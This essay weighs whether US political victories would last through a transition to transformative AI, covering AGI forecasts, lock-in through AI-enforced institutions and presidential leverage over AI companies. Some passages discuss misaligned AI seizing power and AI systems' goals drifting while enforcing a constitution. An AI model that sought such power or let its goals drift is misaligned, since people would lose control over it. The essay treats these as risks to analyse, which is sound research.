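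In November the group revised its forecasts much more sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

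Many kinds of evidence influenced them, but the biggest single source was a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration.

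METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. The earlier period used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. However, METR noted that further automation could make its estimate too low.

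The forecasting record of Lifland and colleagues is another reason for caution. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from the METR report. Their new estimates come from several methods, most of which point to 2027 or 2028, but these methods rely on overlapping evidence from the same company, so if that evidence is misleading, most of the estimates will be wrong together.

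The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is at the slow end. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the panel with other forecasters. The institute surveyed it in April and May 2026, before the METR report, and its median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose last prediction this year is "AGI 2027". That prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make it true, and it gives us no usable number for h.

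Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of nearly 2,000 contributors, falls between these extremes. In early 2026 its forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*. The forecast date also depends on the exact question. In July, the medians listed on the site were October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker kind.

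The arrival of transformative AI depends on AI's effects rather than its abilities, so it is different from each of these events. A company might have superhuman AI researchers for a year or more before much changes outside the company. AI could also transform the economy while still failing the panel's test on some tasks.

If we nevertheless treat the dates as medians for the transition and use the six-year half-life again, Metaculus' 2033 gives an expected share of about 46%. The panel's 2050 gives 20% if the yearly chance is constant, and 6% if the transition is certain to come in 2050. Even the slower forecast leaves a share worth counting, but its size depends on how likely the panel thinks the transition is in the next ten years, which we can't tell from a median.

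Recent experience somewhat favours the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but we can't infer from 18 months of rapid progress how long the last obstacles will take. Premise 1 requires only a substantial chance within ten years, and on this evidence it seems considerably less likely to be wrong than a confident prediction of 2027.

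### The case against planning around AGI

Some critics think that nobody should set priorities by such forecasts. Müller and Spielkamp argue this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which works on AI accountability. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter, but they object to treating AGI as a fact about the future that politics must adapt to, because they see it as one outcome that societies could promote or avoid.

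The forecasts support part of this complaint. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and its forecasters are campaigning for one, starting with a pause across the industry. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a slower pace, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagree. The h in the formula therefore depends partly on politics, so a political victory might change when the transition comes as well as who is in charge when it does.

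Müller and Spielkamp also accuse longtermists of false precision. They argue that a probability of AGI by 2030, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin tosses, is an opinion about something that has never happened, and that averaging many opinions does not turn them into data. They add that once someone multiplies even a 1% risk by nearly infinite future generations, no present concern can outweigh the result.

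The first of these points applies to the table above, so its 38% is not a measurement. The formula is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Moving the median from 5 to 50 years cuts the expected share to a fifth, from 55% to 11%, which is a big difference but far smaller than the range of opinion about whether the transition would fix anything permanently. The objection to multiplying by infinite generations is fair when someone uses that multiplication to justify any project with a tiny chance of success, but it has less force against a claim about a chance of 25% or 50%.

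Their remaining objection is that extinction seems like a neutral concern because everyone opposes it, and so it pushes aside disputes over rights and power. They describe another route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations erode democracy and weakened democracies then cannot coordinate against serious threats. They think longtermists give this route too little attention. Someone persuaded by this would defend courts, elections and open debate whatever the arrival date, which would affect only how urgently they did so.

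### Whether short timelines favour political work

An early arrival date may raise the value of some work without raising the value of political work in particular. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to transformative AI, published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* in 2026. The note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is.

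The note divides the long-run value of an effort into two kinds. Let p be the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and V the value of the future if humanity avoids it. Then:

- takeover impact = Δp × V
- trajectory impact = p × ΔV

Preventing AI takeover achieves little if the future would go badly anyway, and improving the future achieves little if AI is going to take over. Suppose that the probability of avoiding takeover (p) is 0.8 and the value of the future if takeover is avoided (V) is 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future. Raising p by 0.01 then adds 0.003 to the expected value, and raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008.

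Most of the political fights in this debate concern V. Forethought gives preventing AI-enabled coups and improving society's epistemic conditions as examples of trajectory impact, and protecting limits on presidential power and norms of open debate fits the same category. A law that makes developers test their models for dangerous behaviour mainly affects p. Many political projects affect both.

For work on takeover, the note finds the highest leverage if full automation comes in 2 to 10 years. To compare the value of V across the three dates, two people, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them. The four were avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as pandemics and great-power wars, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining. Mia got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045.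 Will got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. (Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Both consider avoiding takeover most valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2035. If it arrives in 2027, AI would probably improve so fast that a small group could seize control, and institutions would have little time to respond. By 2045, they expect China to be much more likely to lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is likelier under Chinese leadership. On their numbers, avoiding takeover in 2035 is worth about 30–50% more than avoiding it in 2027. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore work on the 2027 scenario only if doing so would lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. According to the note, this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can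 start at once, because few others would have time to act. It is less plausible for donors, since it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

Trajectory work, by contrast, has the highest leverage on timelines of more than ten years. More time means more safety research and probably slower progress after automation, so p is higher and an improvement in V is less likely to be wasted. Forethought is unsure whether people could also achieve a larger ΔV. People would understand the problems better and have more resources, but those who worry about AI safety are unusually close to the leading companies now and would probably lose some of the influence this gives them.

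Mia and Will express little confidence in any of this. They call their work a rough research note and some of its numbers "illegible guesses", and they say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their results for 2035 differ by a factor of four, mainly because Mia puts the chance of good enough values gaining power at 65% and Will puts it at 19.5%. The distinction between the two kinds of impact is more useful than the figures, and it is enough to show that short timelines alone don't make the case for every kind of political work.

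The note's result for trajectory work seems to conflict with the fading formula, which favours early dates, because the two cover different work. Forethought includes all the work that people could do before the transition, much of it years from now, while the formula covers a single victory won today. With a six-year half-life, a victory at the end of 2026 would have 89% of its strength left at the end of 2027, 35% at the end of 2035 and 11% at the end of 2045, which is an eighth of the 2027 figure. A higher chance of avoiding takeover could offset that drop by itself only if the chance, p, were below one in eight on the 2027 schedule.

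Resources can grow over the same years. According to the note, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and 18 years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 5 and 55. So if the transition is two decades away, by the note's reasoning, a longtermist has good reason to build organisations, train people and develop ideas, but much weaker reason to spend heavily on the 2028 election, unless a victory would be durable or would help to win later elections.

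The common argument that we should act as if the date were early, because only work for an early transition is urgent, is right for many one-off campaigns. Someone who prepares for 2028 and turns out to be wrong can still change plans in 2029. But Forethought points out that some work for long timelines, including some political work, loses much of its value if postponed. Candidates who start in state or junior national offices need years to reach more powerful ones, so supporting them is more useful if the date is 2035 or 2045, but the support has to start well before then.

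### When the transition comes before the vote

An election can affect the transition only if it takes place in time. The fading formula assumed a victory today, but the next presidential election is about two years away and the winner takes office in January 2029. For a battle that is s years away, the expected share has to be multiplied by the chance that the transition has not yet arrived, which is 2^(−s/m) on the same assumptions. Here are the results for a six-year half-life:

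| Median arrival of the transition | Victory today | Victory in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86% | 21% |
| 2 years | 75% | 38% |
| 5 years | 55% | 41% |
| 10 years | 38% | 33% |
| 50 years | 11% | 10% |
| 100 years | 6% | 6% |

An earlier transition is always better for a victory today, but for a victory in two years, the expected share peaks when the median transition date is three to four years away and drops steeply for earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's November forecast falls in that steep range. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, there is a similar chance that it will do so before anyone votes in the next presidential election.

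An early arrival date would not make the election irrelevant, because the transition would take time and many decisions would still lie ahead. Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 at 25%, but still places 85% of the importance in 2029 or later. However, the next president could inherit AI systems, contracts and alliances that leave less to decide. A very early date would also leave no time to replace the people now in power if they are unwilling to listen.

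Most of the people who can act within a year already hold office or work at AI companies. A donor who believes the November forecast would do better to help them than to build a campaign for 2028. A donor who expects AGI around 2050 has time to back a newcomer for a state legislature.

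## Whether transformative AI would make political outcomes permanent

The fading formula estimates how much of a political victory is left when the transition arrives. The remainder matters for the far future only if the transition stops the fading. Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history relied on the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called this idea one of the weakest points of his case and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

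*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values without loss, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of society locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, so people could live through a lock-in without noticing it.

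Other definitions depend on whether anyone can still change the feature. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This leaves out a dictator who could free his subjects at any time in a million-year reign but never wants to. MacAskill treats cases like this as central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). *What is lock-in?* quotes another definition, under which a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This covers the dictator, but it can miss a society whose institutions keep changing within a narrow range.

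MacAskill's example of such a society is a world in which either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon, a power that no other country can resist, after the creation of superintelligent AI. Suppose, for illustration, that one country's hegemony would give a 50% chance of a long-run future in which people can safely dissent, and the other's would give 20%. The odds would shift as soon as one country won, even if the constitution, the ruling party and the name of the state changed a hundred times over the following millennia.

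MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". For him, an effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if its expected duration is a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it predictably changes the expected value of the future.

A permanent law can fail the first of these conditions. Commenting on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Vasco Grilo says that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasted forever, he would credit campaigners with bringing the change forward by only 3 to 10 years, because he expects it would have come anyway. Plant makes the same point about abolition, and it applies to any claim that AI would make a present-day reform permanent.

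### A constitution that AI enforces

Constitutions drift because later generations have to guess what the founders meant, and because officials can ignore them. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how a hegemon could remove both causes of change:

1. It aligns an AGI to the constitution, meaning that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI power to enforce the text, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
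3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the systems now in use, which have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. The text could be tyrannical, or it could guarantee elections and leave nearly everything else to voters. Two rival powers could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it.

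Storage is the easiest part. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake or meteor could damage neighbouring copies together, so the copies need to be far apart.

Keeping an AI's goals fixed is harder while it learns. A commenter under *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on ways to improve the long-term future besides preventing existential catastrophe, argues that new evidence could change the meaning of the concepts used to express an AI's goals. For example, an AI built to protect "persons" might understand the word differently after meeting new kinds of mind. The commenter also notes that rational agents sometimes act at random, so an AI that ruled for long enough might end the lock-in by chance.

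Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies for drift. The institution could reset its AI systems often, put hard cases to a majority vote of many fresh copies, or let less-informed copies veto shocking decisions. Voting would also deal with most random acts by single systems. A very cautious institution could ban the study of philosophy, or halt technological progress, to prevent unfamiliar questions from arising. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but admit they can't identify every possible source.

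All this requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Aligning AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid any rival AI.

An institution like this would also be hard to overthrow from within. Many governments have fallen because soldiers and officials joined a coup or refused to stop one, and a state whose essential workers are loyal AI systems would not have this weakness. Such a state could also afford to watch everyone else. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch one citizen constantly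 would cost around $88,000 a year, but computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade.

### Rulers, successors and changes of mind

So far, death has limited how long any ruler could hold power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. To rule indefinitely, a leader would need a way to copy a mind faithfully, or at least to stop ageing.

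The historical evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators apparently lose power in some other way before old age kills them. Longer lives would therefore do little to entrench a regime unless it could also prevent coups, revolts and invasions.

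Values also change because children don't fully share those of their parents. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and parents might eventually be able to choose the preferences of their children. A dictator who designed his subjects to love him would not need to spy on them. Values could also stop changing without a dictator, if most parents and companies gave new minds the moral views of the day. Either case would require understanding minds well enough to instil a chosen value and make it last.

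People also change their own minds. MacAskill expects that with a good enough understanding of AI or of the brain, they could choose their exact beliefs and preferences and make them permanent. A believer might make his faith immune to evidence, or a party member might make her loyalty irrevocable to prove it sincere. Someone who chose to obey a religious teacher, and to go on wanting to obey him, would have no wish to reverse the choice. This would matter for the far future mainly if such people also held power for a very long time.

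### Fewer shocks from outside

New technology has repeatedly changed which values and groups prevail. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have made every major invention. Finnveden and colleagues think it could stop mattering earlier, because an already dominant coalition with unlimited loyal AI could probably withstand any single invention.

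Foreign rivals are another cause of change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Rivals can also unsettle a regime without fighting. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government or a hegemon would face neither kind of pressure.

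AI might produce a hegemon by widening a small lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate this with two economies on the same growth path, one of them a single unit of time ahead. If growth is exponential, with size eᵗ at time t, the leader is always about 2.7 times as large. If the growth rate rises over time, so that size is e^(t²), the ratio is e^(2t+1), which makes the leader about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. For a small lead to produce a hegemon this way, AI must keep raising the growth rate for long enough, and the laggard must fail to copy, steal from or attack the leader before it is too late.

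Even without a hegemon, borders could become permanent if territory became much easier to defend than to seize. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways around them, so permanent borders would require an advantage that no later invention overcame. MacAskill thinks this is plausible for star systems because they are so far apart. Whoever claimed them first could then keep them, and the rules for dividing them up might matter more than any later war. There might be little time to write those rules, since he estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output.

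Hutchinson doubts that the first wave of space settlement would determine so much. In an exchange with another commenter, she expects people to launch probes early and faster, later ones to overtake them. She grants that a sudden acceleration of technology could change this.

### From ten years to forever

A government could pass the point of no return well before these technologies for permanent rule exist. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

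The doubling makes long survival much more likely. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the regime has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which add up to 10,230 years, and a 17% chance of completing seventeen, which add up to 1.3 million years. A regime that faced the same 10% risk every decade, as in the fading formula, would have practically no chance of reaching even 10,000 years. But the result depends heavily on the risk at each stage. If the chance of success at each stage is 50%, the chance of completing ten stages is only 0.1%. The regime has a good chance of lasting forever only if the risk shrinks over time. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of never failing is about 81%.

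MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already be an example of lasting political influence. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States develops superintelligence first, and AI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future in the direction they wanted. This is also the clearest account of how a contest in 2028 could matter, since winning it could give the victors the means to make their influence last.

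Rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill expects people who secure power for a short time to want to keep it longer, because power helps with almost any goal and giving it up might let someone worse take over.

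Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. This is a good argument that something will become permanent, but it gives little reason to care about the next election, which would hardly affect a lock-in 1,000 years from now. The case for urgency depends entirely on the claim that AI will soon raise the yearly chance.

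MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. Suppose, for illustration, that the future will be either good or bad, with even odds today. The variance would fall by a third if events by 2100 moved the chance of a good future to 79% or 21%. If events other than extinction and disempowerment accounted for half of that fall, they alone would move the chance to about 70% or 30%.

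### Extinction, AI takeover and human power

Longtermists who doubt that politics has lasting effects usually work on preventing extinction instead. Hutchinson notes that ten years ago most longtermists did, and that many now work on risks such as extreme concentration of human power. People gave her three reasons for the change. Alignment looks more promising than it once did. AI is improving too fast for governments to keep up, but slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans to control it. The US government is more hostile to safety legislation than longtermists had expected, and it respects the separation of powers less than they had expected.

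She is unsure how far she agrees with them. Longtermists may have changed their priorities because American politics has become more tribal, or because more of the public worries about concentrated power than about extinction, and neither reason would show that the new priorities are right. She also has a strong intuition that the effects of actions fade. But she doubts that anyone should trust intuitions about this, since the world after superintelligence would be unrecognisable.

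In a comment on her post, MacAskill argues that extinction is less special than it seems. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably evolve to build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If each of these chances is 50%, and the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction prevents an empty future in only a quarter of cases, so its value falls by 75%. He sees a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. Another commenter asks whether the estimate of less than 1% allows for mirror life, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, or for future technologies that could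 destroy the world more easily.

MacAskill thinks AI takeover would hardly ever leave the future empty, because the AI systems would go on to build their own civilisation and spread into space. He also thinks the human species would probably survive, because keeping it alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, and it would be enough for a few AI systems to want this slightly. Others in the discussion find extinction more likely. Either way, anyone who says takeover would be bad for the long run is comparing two civilisations and judging the AI one worse. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare American with Chinese hegemony.

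The parallel holds in principle, but ranking two human governments may be harder than predicting that a civilisation with alien goals would be worse than a human one, because both governments' successors will change beyond recognition. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures could also differ dramatically in value. That is a reason to think much is at stake, but it doesn't help us decide which government to prefer.

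Permanent human rule can be worse than a small risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which governments could form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. The world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, reducing the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it.

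Preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if no later catastrophe undoes it. Ben Millwood, another commenter under Hutchinson's post, notes that people who expect the risk of such a catastrophe to fall far enough usually appeal to space settlement, because no single disaster could then wipe out humanity. But settlement that protects the species might also protect its ideas and social structures. Millwood accepts that one could reasonably expect only survival to become permanent, but anyone who argues this has to explain why ideas and social structures would not.

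MacAskill also reported a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. He asked respondents how they would assign a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on public reasoning and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the attendees. The survey is weak evidence of how some specialists' priorities have changed and hardly any evidence of which risk is greater. The ranking also depends on where people already work, and MacAskill guesses that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as preventing extreme concentration of human power.

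### Whether earlier politics would survive the transition

Rapid technological change has usually disrupted existing power structures, and the transition to transformative AI would bring more rapid change than any earlier period. Hutchinson raises this as a reason AI might erase earlier political gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress within a decade. A president elected in 2028 could lose control of events to a company, a general or a foreign state.

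MacAskill replies by comparing the upheaval to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison supports the claim that the upheaval will end, but not the claim that who held power at the start affects the outcome.

A better reply is that upheaval gives leaders a motive to entrench themselves. Surveillance that protects a government from revolt could also protect the public from home-made bioweapons, so it would be easy to justify. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could compress so many wars and power shifts into a human lifetime that even leaders who only wanted to survive might have to make their societies far more stable. The people in office when the upheaval begins would have the first opportunity to entrench themselves, including through AI-enabled coups, though others might push them aside. So the objection should lower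 our estimate of how much a victory matters, but not to zero. If there is a 50% chance that the transition makes some political arrangement permanent, and a 20% chance that the influence of whoever won in 2028 survives until then, the chance of both is 10%.

Misaligned AI could also make the political outcome irrelevant by taking power from every human faction. Forethought's formula for trajectory impact already accounts for this risk. A 20% chance of takeover reduces the benefit by a fifth, and only someone who thinks takeover is nearly certain would discount almost all of it.

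Human rulers can lock in their rule only if their AI systems obey them, so progress on alignment makes AI takeover less likely but permanent dictatorship more feasible. A commenter named Bella suggests to Hutchinson that a totalitarian ruler might also make a takeover more likely to succeed by handing more control to AI to stay in power.

### Whether societies would converge anyway

If every surviving society ended up with much the same values, it would hardly matter who won the early contests. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares such convergence to a planet's gravity, which pulls in anything that comes close enough. Perhaps any reasonably decent civilisation would eventually work out what is good and do it.

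In an economic version of the argument, moral goals come to dominate spending as people get richer. Suppose that someone's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra unit spent on herself adds less than the one before, while each unit spent on doing good adds the same amount. She therefore spends her first 1,000 on herself and everything beyond that on doing good, which is 99.9% of her wealth if she has a million. In a very rich future, even people with only a weak wish to do good would spend nearly all their resources on it.

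Someone with an unlimited appetite for resources would still spend them according to her own idea of the good. She might build endless temples to her god, collect things without limit, or try to outlive everyone else. An immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it in case it changed him. Competition also doesn't have to make all societies alike, since people who understood the pressure could cooperate to resist it.

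A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a narrower kind of convergence, arguing that people who want to do what is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to agree as they share evidence. Someone who just wants to help chickens and someone who just wants to help cows may never agree, because their dispute isn't about facts. Finnveden and colleagues similarly allow that institutions that keep asking moral questions might end up behaving alike. If so, it would matter less which moral view prevails at the transition, and more whether the winners remain willing to question their own views.

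### Permanent, but for better or worse?

A feature can become permanent even if no one can predict whether that would be good. Leaders who never die might cling to their errors, or they might become wiser than anyone could in a normal lifespan. Preventing immortality would then have a lasting effect, but no one could know in advance whether that effect would be good or bad, so it would fail MacAskill's third condition.

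His estimate about variance doesn't remove this problem. Let V be the value of the future and X everything that happens this century. Then

Var(V) − E[Var(V | X)] = Var(E[V | X])

The left side is the expected fall in variance. The right side measures how much the future's expected value varies with how the century goes. A fall of a third therefore implies that some versions of this century leave much better prospects than others. But X includes everything up to 2100. In the example with odds of 79% and 21%, an observer in 2100 could see which kind of world had come about. A voter in 2028 who had no idea which candidate made the better world more likely would still put the chance of a good future at 50% under either candidate.

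In his comment under Hutchinson's post, MacAskill accepts that cluelessness lowers his figure of more than 50%, "but not by enough" to bring it down to the level of extinction. He doesn't give a revised figure. His reasons are more convincing for some outcomes than for others. He argues against a global dictatorship on the grounds that people who seize such power are more likely than average to be cruel, that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument, and that groups with different moral views would lose the chance to bargain. These reasons apply whichever party the dictator came from, and they don't help anyone choose between two candidates who would both leave office on time.

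A commenter on *Against Maxipok* leans towards thinking that most harmful lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the future worth less than a tenth of what it could have been. If so, the political contests with lasting stakes are mainly those that could cause or prevent such a lock-in, which probably excludes a fight over tax rates.

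## How the holders of power could shape the transition

Governments could cause or prevent a lock-in through four main channels: a president's power over AI companies; the strength of courts, legislatures and elections; AI laws; and relations between the United States and China. A contest over any of these matters for the long run only if another winner would have acted differently, the difference lasts until the transition, and it affects what happens then. These conditions correspond roughly to contingency, persistence and significance.

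### Presidential power over AI companies

An American president can put heavy pressure on AI companies without a new law. Much of the leverage comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's own terms restricted the use of its models in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

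The Pentagon did carry out its second threat, which was to label Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Another Trump order more or less demands 30 days' access to frontier models before their release, according to TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI*. Companies can't easily escape such pressure by moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* compares such a move to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and predicts that the executive branch would respond at once.

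Both administrations therefore turned to the same statute, and free-market critics objected both times. The Mercatus Center called parts of Biden's order a significant overreach of presidential authority, and a scholar at the Cato Institute called the Pentagon's threat an overstep by the executive. But Biden wanted information about dangerous models, while Hegseth wanted a company to drop its limits on military use. Each president inherits this power, so its purpose depends on who is in office.

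A new president can quickly undo a predecessor's executive actions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. An executive order signed in 2029 would probably matter for the transition only if its signer or an ally were still president when the transition came.

In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd builds his case on this power. The argument has four steps:

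1. Americans already dislike AI, and job losses and accidents will make them dislike it more.
2. Candidates in 2028 will therefore probably campaign on caution about AI.
3. A president who sincerely shares the concern could easily slow development and force companies to take safety measures.
4. This would improve the odds of a good outcome.

He expects nearly every candidate to sound cautious about AI by the general election. He cites a June 2026 poll in which people concerned about AI outnumbered those excited about it by three to one, and supporters of mandatory safety standards outnumbered supporters of no regulation by about ten to one, with negligible differences between the parties. He therefore wants people to find or persuade sincere candidates before the primaries. He also thinks the most careful forecasts put much of the probability of powerful AI in the 2029–2033 term.

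The main reply is that voters can hold an opinion on AI without voting on it. One of Herd's commenters cites a poll in which 7% of voters named immigration as their top issue, 4% named foreign policy, and AI did not appear. When the pollsters asked which party was better on AI, 51% saw no difference or did not care. The commenter concludes that AI will not decide many primary votes. Herd conceded that AI probably won't be among the top one or two concerns by then. But because voters' top concerns are so scattered, he thinks as many voters could come to name AI as name immigration without much of a push, and that this would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire.

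The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats took both chambers of Congress, gave mixed evidence on how much voters care about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* compares this with an earlier Wisconsin poll, in which voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The difference may be partly due to the questions, because people are more likely to agree that a named issue matters than to name it themselves. Much of the anger was also about the data centres as buildings. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found big majorities against a data centre in their own community, and voters backed restrictions in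 nearly all of about 40 local ballots. It is now hard to claim that voters ignore AI, but someone worried about their electricity bill may not care whether a candidate has thought about losing control of AI.

Herd's argument has a weakness that doesn't depend on polls. He thinks the government will probably assert control over advanced AI once the danger is plain, and compares today's despair about official inaction to the despair about COVID in January 2020. A commenter adds that a president who saw AI as a danger to his own family would act vigorously, whatever voters or lobbyists wanted. If they are right, almost any president would act, and the primaries matter less. Herd's argument requires a period when the danger is clear enough to move a president who is already concerned, but not one who isn't. That period might last only months, though a few months could still matter a good deal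 if AI research speeds up sharply.

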